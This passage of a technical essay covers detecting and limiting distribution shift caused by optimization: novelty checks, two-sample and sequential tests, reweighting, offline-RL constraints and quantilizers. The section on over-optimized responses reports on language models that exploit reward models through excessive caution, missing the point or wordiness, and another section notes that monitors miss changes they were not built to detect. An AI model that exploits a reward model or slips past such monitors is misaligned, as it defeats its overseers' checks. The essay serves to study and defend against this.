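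Density checks can fail even on images that are plainly new. Generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles often give a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking instead whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, the region that nearly all its samples come from. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start by observing that the typical set may differ from the region of highest density.

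The most probable outcome can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Most attempts give roughly 10 tails, because there are so many ways to arrange them. An optimizer that makes 100,000 attempts and keeps the sequence with the most heads will end up with all heads about 93% of the time. A check for improbable sequences won't flag that result, since no sequence is more probable, but a typicality check will.

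A novelty check can detect a pure frequency shift if the shift changes something the check measures. But an optimizer might instead favour sequences in which the first 10 flips are tails and the rest are heads. Every sequence with 10 tails is equally probable, so a typicality check based on that probability would miss the shift.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that typical sets explain the failure on house numbers. They argue that even unlimited samples from a collection of animals and vehicles would not include a house number, so the supports probably don't overlap and the models' density estimates are wrong. They also object that choosing the typical set over other sets with similar properties is arbitrary. If they are right, a better model could fix this failure, but a support-based check would still miss a frequency shift.

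### Distance to the training data

A nearest-neighbour check measures how far an input is from the closest training examples, and the result here depends heavily on which neighbour it uses. If it uses the distance to the 5th nearest training plan, a new plan in A can look familiar because the sample contains 10 plans from A. If it uses the distance to the 50th nearest, that neighbour must lie outside A, so the new plan will look unusual if A is far from everything else.

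An isolation forest splits the data at random until each case is alone, and treats cases that need few splits as outliers. A few splits may separate A from the other plans, but separating its 10 members from one another takes more. A lone odd plan can therefore look more unusual than a member of a small, close group.

Another common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the average of the training data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. It can be misleading when the data form separate groups. If ordinary plans form two groups of equal size and A lies halfway between them, the plans in A are closest to the average and so look the most typical.

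Novelty checks on neural networks usually measure distance between the network's internal features, not between raw inputs. Li and colleagues say that such a check tests whether an input produces features far from those seen in training. An input from a different distribution can still produce features close to those, because training may not require the network to learn the features that would reveal the difference.

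One demonstration used an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. The features it computed for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

This experiment tests unseen classes rather than a frequency shift. The training data contained no dogs, so a working check should have flagged them, whereas a support-based check stays silent under a frequency shift even when it works as intended. But the experiment does show how a network can discard information that a check needs. If the scorer's features didn't record the tax exemption, no check on those features could tell plans that used it from otherwise similar plans.

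Larger models learn more features, but this only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of new classes. They trained it on examples of the new classes, which a real novelty check wouldn't have. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

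They also found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best on one collection of new images could make the check worse on another. As with the flagging budget, making a check more sensitive to one kind of change can make it less sensitive to others, and the training data don't show which change will occur.

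### When uncertainty fires on familiar inputs

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about its answer. The simplest measure is the probability a classifier gives to its top label, and a low value counts as a warning. Another is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task.

Uncertainty reflects what a model hasn't learned, so it can be high even for inputs within the support of the training data. The 10 plans from A may be too few to determine how to rate other plans from A, in which case several separately trained scorers might disagree about them. If they do, an uncertainty check could warn the developer about A even though no support-based check does.

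But a model can be confident and wrong. If every scorer in an ensemble learned the tax-bill shortcut described earlier, they would agree on the wrong ratings.

More data can also remove the uncertainty without removing the error. Li and colleagues point out that uncertainty caused by limited data shrinks as a model is trained on more data of the same kind. With a thousand times as many plans, the sample would include about 10,000 from A. If the scorers then rated A correctly, no warning would be needed. But if the scorers have limited capacity, training might still reduce their accuracy on A to improve it on common plans, and they could all make the same mistakes with little disagreement.

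Li and colleagues observed a related effect in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. They trained it with a method that represents uncertainty about the classifier's parameters. As they added training data, it became worse at detecting images from other classes.

Uncertainty checks also flag ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label may be correct. Uncertainty was high on these photographs, although they came from the training distribution. Uncertainty checks separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images. On average, those thresholds also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

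The checks did worse with BART, a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate. At the same kind of threshold, they let through more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. Like the dog experiment, these tests measure how often checks miss new data, not how checks respond to frequency shifts. The tests also show that an uncertainty alarm doesn't prove an input is new, since a familiar but ambiguous input can trigger one.

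Developers can train a model to be uncertain about chosen examples of unusual inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection of most kinds of new image but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding an "unfamiliar" class worked only when the new inputs resembled the examples used to train it. A classifier that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. For a rare set, the developer would similarly need to know what kinds of plan to include in the examples.

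### Agents that ask for help

An agent that acts over many steps needs a check that fires before it makes a mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall.

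The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which had trained with coins in random places. Five versions of the check used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Two others used Deep SVDD, one on the game's images and one on the agent's internal features. The researchers set each threshold using scores recorded in the training environment, then tested each method on 1,000 levels.

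All the methods did better than never asking for help. But the uncertainty checks usually fired only when the agent reached the wall, after it had missed the coin, and they did worse than asking at random moments. Deep SVDD did about as well as random asking, and its requests showed no connection with the coin.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two other systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The system that received the game images asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that received the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. During training, running to the right had been enough to collect it.

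Plaut, a co-author of that work, reports newer results in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. In this version, once the agent asks for help, the helper controls it for the rest of the level. An ensemble and Deep SVDD still didn't beat a rule that asked for help at random at the start of a level. Asking based on the agent's highest action probability did beat it, as did asking with a fixed probability on every step. The fixed-probability rule did best, but only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent loses little by asking late. It would be a poor rule if pursuing the wrong goal caused damage straight away.

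The agents in these tests had never seen a misplaced coin in training, so the test coin positions were outside the training support. A novelty check should detect this more easily than a change in frequency. A closer test of a frequency shift would use agents that had seen a few misplaced coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained such agents, and the more often the coin was in a random place during training, the less likely they were to ignore it later. If one training level in a thousand had a misplaced coin, a support-based check would have no basis for flagging such levels when they became common, whether or not the agent had learned to go for the coin.

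Plaut also distinguishes the two problems. His research programme concerns agents that fail in unfamiliar situations, and he explicitly excludes failures that occurred in training but were too rare for anyone to notice.

### Over-optimized responses that stand out

Some experiments with language models suggest that novelty checks can detect excessive optimization. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, found that responses produced by excessive optimization can look very different from a model's earlier responses. They trained a reward model with an information bottleneck, which keeps information that helps to predict human preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. Many over-optimized responses appeared as outliers in the bottleneck's latent space, the compressed set of features from which the reward model calculates its score. The researchers didn't see this pattern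 in a reward model without a bottleneck.

In a later, larger study, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. They compared each model's responses before and after reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 identify responses that exploited the reward model by checking for excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and wordy or repetitive text. The exploitative responses were consistently much further than the others from the original model's average response, measured by Mahalanobis distance.

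To turn this distance into a check, the researchers assumed the original responses followed a bell curve in many dimensions. Under that assumption, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so they could calculate how often an original response would be at least as far from the average as the response being checked. They flagged the response if this probability was below 1%. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in reinforcement learning, then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward model.

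The budget argument helps explain why this can work. A bottleneck leaves fewer ways for an ordinary response to look unusual, so a check can cover more of them with the same number of false alarms. It also keeps the features that determine the reward, which an optimizer has to change to raise its score. In a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate exploitation. Even in the bottleneck's latent space, two simpler distance measures failed to separate the exploitative responses.

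Image classifiers provide related evidence. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* reports that a measure taken from the bottleneck can detect unfamiliar images much better than a classifier's uncertainty does. But one of the models tested had a bottleneck and still didn't detect them well.

If the original model's output is unfiltered, the over-optimized responses formally can't have left its support, though they may have been rare within it. The check can flag responses inside the support too. With a threshold of 1%, it would flag about 1% of the original responses if the bell curve fitted well. If it later flagged 50% of responses, the flagged region would be about 50 times as common as before. This can happen within the support, and the budget argument predicts it when an optimizer favours inputs that the check happens to flag.

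This explanation is more plausible because Miao and colleagues keep only the samples within a region of high probability, to make the bell curve fit better. This removes some of the least typical responses from the comparison, so a kind of response that the original model occasionally produced could later count as an outlier, even if the sample had included an example of it.

The kinds of exploitation also suggest that the behaviours were rare in the original model, not absent. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests or repeat themselves before any reinforcement learning, and training could make these habits common. But the distances alone can't rule out that some responses were effectively new. A better test would draw many responses from the original model and look for the same behaviour. If 8,192 independent responses contained no example, the behaviour's original frequency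 could still be as high as 0.037%, which best-of-1,000 could raise to about 31%.

These results are good evidence that a novelty check can detect some frequency shifts, but the experiments covered conspicuous forms of exploitation. GPT-4 could label only the exploits it recognized, and long or overcautious answers are easy to tell from ordinary ones. In the running example, a reward model that couldn't tell valid exemption claims from invalid ones might give both the same latent features. A check on those features would then flag both kinds of claim or neither.

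## Monitoring frequencies across many inputs

A novelty check examines one input at a time, but a frequency can only be measured across many. The training distribution would occasionally produce a plan from A, but hardly ever ten in a thousand. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe the same problem in hospitals. If a system that reads eye scans is used mainly in clinics with poorer equipment, each scan may still resemble some scan in the original data. Koch et al. therefore compare whole samples instead of looking for outliers.

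### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. It has four steps:

1. Describe each input by one or more numbers, such as 1 for a plan in A and 0 for any other plan.
2. Calculate how much the old and new samples differ.
3. Find out how large that difference gets by chance, for example by repeatedly shuffling the old and new inputs together and splitting them at random.
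4. Raise an alarm if the real difference is larger than all but, say, 5% of the chance differences.

Suppose the developer already counts the plans in A, and best-of-10 has raised their share from 0.1% to 1%. A batch of 1,000 new plans then contains about 10 from A instead of 1. An alarm that goes off at five or more would catch this shift 97% of the time, and would go off in 0.4% of batches if the share were still 0.1%.

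A developer who doesn't know which category matters has to compare many numbers at once. They can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number, which finds the largest gap between the old and new shares of inputs below any given value. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold. They can also use a kernel test, which compares how similar inputs are within each sample with how similar they are between the old and new samples.

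### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A classifier can also search for the informative features. The developer labels the training inputs "old" and recent inputs "new", trains the classifier on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can't do better than guessing.

The classifier's output also gives an estimate of the density ratio. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, the best possible classifier gives input x a probability of being new of

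c(x) = Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)),

so w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)). After best-of-1,000, this probability is 99.8% for a plan in A and 27% for any other plan, which gives the ratios of 632 and 0.37 from earlier.

Accuracy is a poor way to score this classifier while A is still rare. If A has risen only to 1%, even the best classifier is right 50.45% of the time, and distinguishing that from guessing takes more than 30,000 held-out plans. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) instead compared the classifier's average raw score on old and new images. A raw score loses less information than accuracy because it can give a plan in A much more influence than an ordinary plan.

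### How much data the tests needed

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*, using two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the new images in various ways and gave each test between 10 and 10,000 of them. One alteration changed only the class frequencies, by removing 10%, 50% or all of the images in one of the ten classes. The table gives detection rates for the best method overall, which ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of an ordinary image classifier.

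| New images | Strong rotation, movement and zoom | One class made rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 7% |
| 500 | 87% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 70% |

The frequency shift was hard to detect partly because it was small, since removing a tenth of the data makes everything else only 11% more common. When the new sample contained images from a single class, some of them moderately distorted, the same method detected the change every time with just 20 images.

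Classifiers trained to tell old images from new ones did worse in this comparison, especially with little data. Averaged over all the shifts, their detection rate was 21% with 100 new images, compared with 47% for the best method. With 10,000 images, the rates were 67% and 79%.

In the 2024 study of eye scans, such classifiers did best. They detected every simulated shift towards poorer images, or towards patients with additional conditions, using 500 scans from each distribution for training and 500 for testing. When the new scans were worse than any in the original data, 100 for training and 50 for testing were enough. Detecting the frequency shifts took several times as much data as detecting a shift to new situations, but the amount was still practical.

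### Accumulating evidence one input at a time

A developer who runs a separate test on every batch will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting at least one exceeds 50% after 14 tests. Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) trace sequential tests back at least to Abraham Wald's 1945 work and explain the modern versions as a form of betting.

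A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the simplest version, each input x multiplies her money by Q(x)/P(x). If nothing has changed, this ratio averages 1, so she can't expect to gain. The chance that her money ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long she plays. Reaching 100 therefore counts as 100-to-1 evidence of a shift.

If A has risen to 1%, each plan in A multiplies her money by 10, and each other plan multiplies it by about 0.991. The logarithm of her money grows on average by

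0.01 × log 10 + 0.99 × log 0.991 ≈ 0.014

per plan, which is the KL divergence between Q and P. Reaching 100 takes about log 100 / 0.014, or 330 plans. (The true average is somewhat higher, because the money grows in jumps that overshoot the target.)

In this example, the most damaging shifts are also the quickest to detect. After best-of-1,000, the KL divergence is 3.7 nats, and one or two plans are usually enough to detect the shift, since a single plan in A multiplies the money by 632. If A's share has only doubled to 0.2%, detection takes about 12,000 plans, but the scorer's error rate has risen only from 0.14% to 0.18%.

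### When nobody knows which category matters

These calculations assume that the developer already monitors A and knows its new share. Otherwise, the bettor can divide her money among many possibilities. With 1,000 candidate features, she puts a thousandth of it on each, so the bet on A must grow to 100,000 times its stake instead of 100 times. That takes about 820 plans if A rises to 1%, and three or four if it rises to 63%. With a million features, it takes about 1,300 plans if A rises to 1%. The number of plans needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but A must be one of those features.

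Learning the relevant feature from raw inputs can take far more data. In the 2023 study by Koch and colleagues, one new sample contained only women, who made up 60% of the original patients. Someone who could read each patient's sex in the records would have about 100-to-1 evidence of this shift after nine patients. In the 2024 study, a classifier that had only the scans needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift in patient sex 79% of the time. Doctors can't see the difference between men's and women's scans.

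The size of the density ratio also matters. Koch and colleagues simulated shifts to a single ethnic group and found them easier to detect when the group was rare in the original data. A shift to Asian patients, about 6% of the training scans, multiplies their frequency by about 18, and the classifier detected it every time with 500 training images. A shift to Latin American patients, about 69% of the training scans, multiplies their frequency by only 1.4, and the classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect it near-perfectly.

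A test can also miss a shift completely if it works on a summary of each input, such as another model's output, and the summary stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues think such cases are very unlikely unless an opponent is trying to cause them. Optimization could also cause them if developers discard whatever the test flags, because that would select for changes the test doesn't detect.

### Betting without knowing the new distribution

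WATCH applies the betting idea to a model's prediction errors. Once the true answer for a new case is available, it ranks the model's error on that case among its errors on stored cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the bettor makes money only if errors become unusually large or small. Each bet can multiply her money by at most 1.5, so she needs at least 12 cases to reach 100 times her starting amount.

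A plain version of this test raises an alarm even if the new cases are easier than the old ones. WATCH therefore runs a second bet on the inputs alone. When that bet detects a shift, WATCH starts using a classifier to estimate the density ratio and reweights the stored cases to match the new mix of inputs. The main bet then succeeds only if the errors differ from those expected from the reweighted cases. If both bets succeed, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work, but if only the main bet succeeds, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed, as when a new microbe makes an infection more severe in children.

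In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time) remained reliable. The plain test still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted to the change and did not. They also changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets. WATCH detected this after an average of 116 to 190 cases, and the plain test was about as fast. An earlier method that tracks how often the intervals miss took 537 to 803 cases.

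However, a shift counts as "benign" here if the prediction intervals still contain the truth as often as they should, and reweighting may achieve this by widening them. If best-of-1,000 raised the scorer's error rate to 25%, the main bet could still raise no alarm as long as the intervals became wide enough. A developer concerned about frequency shifts would also need to monitor the second bet and the width of the intervals.

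### Re-estimating the error rate from old test cases

A developer who has the density ratios can use them to weight old test cases and estimate how a shift would change the error rate. Unlike reweighted training, this doesn't change the model.

Suppose there are 10,000 labelled test cases, of which 10 are in A. The scorer is wrong about 4 of these and about 10 of the others. The estimated error rate after best-of-1,000 is

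(632 × 4 + 0.37 × 10) / 10,000 ≈ 25%.

This estimate is right, but it depends almost entirely on 10 cases. If the scorer had happened to get 3 of them wrong, the estimate would be 19%, and with 5 wrong it would be 32%.

The coverage coefficient C measures this loss of precision. Uneven weights increase the variance of a weighted average by a factor of roughly C, so n old cases give about as much precision as n/C new ones. Here C is about 400, so the 10,000 old cases give about as much precision as 25 new ones. A sample of 25 would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The actual standard error is slightly larger because the scorer's errors are concentrated in A.

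The estimate can also be badly wrong without looking uncertain. If a smaller test set contained no plan from A, all the weights would be 0.37, and the estimated error rate would be about 0.04%, lower than before the shift. The developer can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. An average of 0.37 means about 63% of the new distribution has no counterpart in the test set.

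### Taking the weights from the optimizer

A developer who controls the optimizer may not need a classifier to estimate the weights. If no two plans tie on score, best-of-n gives each plan a weight of n × u^(n − 1), where u is the share of the base model's plans that score lower than it does. For an ideal optimizer with a KL penalty, the developer can calculate the weights with the earlier formula. The developer can therefore estimate the new error rate before using the optimizer.

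Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) use weights of this kind for protein design in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, such as how brightly they fluoresce, and trains a model to predict fitness from sequence. An optimizer then uses the model to propose better proteins. Because the proposals depend on the training data, the usual guarantees for independent test cases don't apply. Fannjiang and colleagues call this situation feedback covariate shift.

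Their method produces a set of plausible fitness values for each proposed protein. It tests one candidate value at a time:

1. Add the proposed protein to the data with the candidate value as its fitness.
2. For each protein, train a model on all the others and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each error by how much more likely the optimizer is to propose that protein than the original sampling was to include it.
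4. Keep the candidate value unless the proposed protein's error is among the largest 10% by weight.

The resulting set contains the true fitness at least 90% of the time, whatever kind of model the engineer uses. This guarantee holds on average over repeated experiments, not for any particular protein. It also requires that the optimizer stay within the support of the original data and that the relation between sequence and fitness stay fixed. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend the method for choosing an optimizer's settings, because it shows how much uncertainty accompanies a higher predicted fitness.

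If the density ratio is too large for the amount of data, the set will contain every possible value. With 10,000 old cases, for example, a new plan in A would carry about 6% of the total weight (632 out of 10,632). Because this is more than 5%, no candidate value could put the new plan's error among the largest 5% by weight, so a set at the 95% level couldn't exclude any value. Such a set tells the developer little about the plan, but it correctly shows that the data can't support a firm prediction.

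### Harmful and harmless shifts

Every useful optimizer changes frequencies, so an alarm alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Best-of-1,000 picks plans with very high scores, so a monitor that compares those scores with the base model's will raise an alarm almost immediately, whether or not the scorer is perfect.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, concludes that no statistic computed without labels can show whether a shift makes the inputs a model gets wrong more common. The paper's own label-free test raised false alarms on 50% of harmless shifts. Also requiring a fall in the model's confidence cut this to 17%, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. The combined test still failed on a bank marketing dataset, where confidence fell sharply although the shift was harmless. It would also be less reliable for a model that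 is confident in its wrong answers.

A developer could also use a second model to estimate the first one's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method of this kind by Amoukou and colleagues. For the scorer, the second model would have to learn about errors in A from very few examples, so its estimates might be least reliable there, which is where the developer most needs them.

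A few well-chosen labels can be more informative. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model's answers on the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, which in the running example would be the plans in A. Checking ten of these plans would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one error. If A made up 1% of the stream, checking ten random plans would have only about a 5% chance. But the error rate among the chosen plans would be about 40%, so the developer would still have to weight it by A's share to get the overall rate of 0.5%.

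Rabanser and colleagues found that this approach needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were samples. It also identified harmless shifts. In one case, the new photographs showed familiar objects from different angles. The test detected this change easily, but it didn't reduce the model's accuracy. The test even detected a harmless shift between MNIST's standard training and test images, because handwritten sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets.

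*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) estimates the model's average loss over time and raises an alarm only with enough evidence that the loss has risen well above its original level. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but reliable evidence about losses may arrive late. A tax authority, for example, might take a year to reject an invalid claim.

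### Failures before the alarm

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a paper on hospital monitoring, treats an alarm as the start of an investigation into the cause. It also describes a trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the developer in the running example required 10,000-to-1 evidence instead of 100-to-1, detecting a rise in A to 1% would take about 650 plans instead of 330.

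Even the lower threshold lets some mistakes through. When A's share is 1%, the bettor's money almost never reaches 100 before the third plan in A. By then, there is a 78% chance that the scorer has been wrong about at least one of the three. After best-of-1,000, the first winning plan has a 25% chance of being a mistake. The developer can still stop that plan if nobody acts on it before the monitor processes it. If the system acts immediately and the damage is irreversible, an alarm after the first plan is too late to prevent it.

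## Limiting how far frequencies can move

If a single mistake can do lasting damage, an alarm may come too late, so a developer may want to limit the shift in advance. Researchers disagree about how strict the limit should be, most explicitly in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (the probability of each action in each state) from a fixed record of what an earlier policy did.

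A density constraint keeps the new policy's probabilities close to those of the earlier policy, for example by limiting the KL divergence between them. A support constraint allows any action in the record, with any probability. Since records are finite, this usually means any action whose estimated probability under the earlier policy exceeded some threshold. In the running example, a density constraint would limit A's share of the winning plans, while a support constraint with a threshold below 0.1% would let A make up all of them.

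### The case for support constraints

Support constraints were first used to reduce errors in estimating the value of new actions. Many offline methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the highest value they currently estimate for any action in the next state. If an action never occurred in the record, its estimate may be far too high, and the error then spreads to the states that lead to it. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard method on expert data for a simulated running robot. The estimated values became enormous while the actual returns were negative, and more data did not help.

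Both kinds of constraint keep a policy away from unrecorded actions, but Kumar and colleagues argue that density constraints are stricter than necessary. If the earlier policy acted almost at random, a policy that stays close to it will too, even when the data are good enough to learn something better. Their algorithm, BEAR, tries to restrict only which actions the policy uses. When the recorded behaviour was mediocre, BEAR did better than an earlier method with a tighter constraint.

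Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, add that no single constraint strength suits every state. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when joining a highway, some merge well and many hesitate or merge dangerously. A constraint strong enough to preserve stopping at red lights will also preserve the bad merging. In a small maze with narrow corridors and wide rooms, two standard methods with density constraints got stuck in the rooms, where the recorded moves were mostly unhelpful. With weaker constraints, they hit the corridor walls. A new method, ReDS, which relaxes the constraint where recorded behaviour varies, reached the goal 80% of the time.

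ReDS also did well in larger mazes with uneven data. It scored 73 and 53 on the two noisiest datasets, where the best density method scored 55 and 42. The methods were about equal on two less uneven datasets. But BEAR scored 0 on all four, so a support constraint doesn't guarantee success. Singh and colleagues also chose the best version of each policy by its actual performance, which a developer with only a fixed record couldn't do. They acknowledge that density constraints have generally done better than support constraints on the standard benchmarks, where the data are more even.

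Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that some supposed support constraints still favour common actions. One earlier method penalizes each action by minus the logarithm of its old probability, so it penalizes rare actions more than common ones even when both are allowed. This method failed near the goal in a grid where the recorded behaviour chose the right move less and less often as it approached the goal. Gao and colleagues instead use a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, this raised the score from 86.0 to 100.9. The method needs an accurate estimate of where the support ends, because the penalty changes abruptly there.

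Density constraints also limit how much a policy can improve. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu et al., 2025) proves that if the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the new policy's total reward can exceed the old one's by at most a constant times √ε. A poor record can therefore lead to a poor policy even if the record contains the best behaviour. However, the constant is large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, total reward can never exceed 10, so the theorem adds no restriction unless the KL divergence is below 0.005 nats.

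### The price of full freedom inside the support

A support constraint lets a policy rely entirely on an action that the record contains only a few times. Kumar and colleagues quantify this cost. They measure how far a policy can move from the data with a concentrability coefficient, which here combines the largest density ratios over many steps. For their support constraint, the coefficient is at most its value for the earlier policy multiplied by

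1 + γ × (1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) × f),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, ε is the threshold for allowed actions, and f is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that allowed actions can reach. With γ = 0.99 and a small ε, the multiplier is about 9,900 if f is 1% and about 99,000 if f is 0.1%. So the guarantee becomes about ten times weaker when the rarest reachable state becomes ten times rarer.

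The argument for support constraints also assumes that errors in the value estimates stay roughly bounded inside the support. Kumar and colleagues consider this reasonable for very flexible neural networks, especially if the developer gives rare cases more weight. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because flexible networks that fitted the rare training images still made many errors on new rare images, sometimes even with reweighting.

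In the running example, a support constraint would permit an error rate of 40%, because the optimizer could always choose plans from A.

### Allowing the neighbourhood of each recorded action

A support constraint requires an estimate of the earlier policy's probabilities, which is hard to obtain when each action consists of many numbers. Mao and colleagues propose a neighbourhood constraint that doesn't need this estimate. It allows any action within a fixed distance of one recorded for the same state.

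They prove that with enough data these neighbourhoods together approximate the support to within the chosen distance. If d numbers describe each action, halving that distance multiplies the data needed by at least 2^d, which is 64 for six numbers and about a million for twenty. They also prove, for an idealized neural network, that the value estimate for a nearby action can differ only slightly from the estimate for the recorded one. This limits errors about new actions, but it doesn't help if the estimate for the recorded action is wrong.

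In practice, the method uses larger neighbourhoods around poor actions, to encourage a search for better ones, and smaller neighbourhoods around good actions. Its reported results are the best so far on standard benchmarks, and good with noisy or limited data. But one recorded example of an action allows the same neighbourhood as a thousand examples would. The method is therefore a support constraint at a chosen resolution, and does not limit how common a rare action can become.

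### Sampling from the top fraction

A developer can limit the density ratio directly, for example with the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution P by proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction q. In the exact definition from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an output above the cut-off has probability P(x)/q, an output below it has probability zero, and outputs tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to P.

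Under this definition, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under P) / q.

The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are costly, and the bound holds even if the proxy score ranks the costliest ones first.

With q = 0.1 in the running example, A's share rises from 0.1% to 1%. The error rate is then 0.5% (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.001), and the guaranteed limit is 1.4% (10 × 0.14%). The error rate is lower than the limit because ordinary plans contribute most of the original errors and don't become ten times as common.

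A developer can build a quantilizer from samples. If the base model generates 1,000 plans and the developer picks one at random from the best 100, each plan's chance of being the final choice is at most ten times its original probability. A's share is again about 1%. Choosing the single best of the same 1,000 plans would give A a share of 63% and an error rate of 25%. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice from the heap is probably safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples. (*Embedded Agency* (2019) is an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in.)

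Best-of-10 also limits the density ratio to 10, but the output it selects ranks above only about 91% of the base model's outputs on average, compared with 95% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. No method with the same limit can achieve a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer makes the best outputs 10 times as likely, the most the limit allows.

The developer has to apply the limit to whole plans. If an agent instead used q = 0.5 at each of ten steps, the ratios could multiply, making a path 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely.

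### Falling back where examples are few

A quantilizer applies the same limit to every output. Other methods are stricter where there is little data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state exactly as often as the earlier policy did, whatever the action's estimated value. The optimizer can change the other frequencies to improve the policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also describes a variant that can make rarely recorded actions less common but not more common. The variant did better in experiments, but the proof of safety covers only the original rule.

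The proof says that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. *More for Less* (2023) works out how large the threshold must be for this guarantee:

threshold = 32 × V² / (ζ² × (1 − γ)²) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ).

In this formula only, A is the number of actions and S the number of states. V is the largest possible value, ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states because of the 2^S inside the logarithm. For a small problem with 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 5% and a permitted loss of 10% of the largest value, the threshold is about 14 million examples of each action in each state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* used a threshold of 10 in its experiments, which seemed to offer the best compromise. The method may work well at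 that threshold, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

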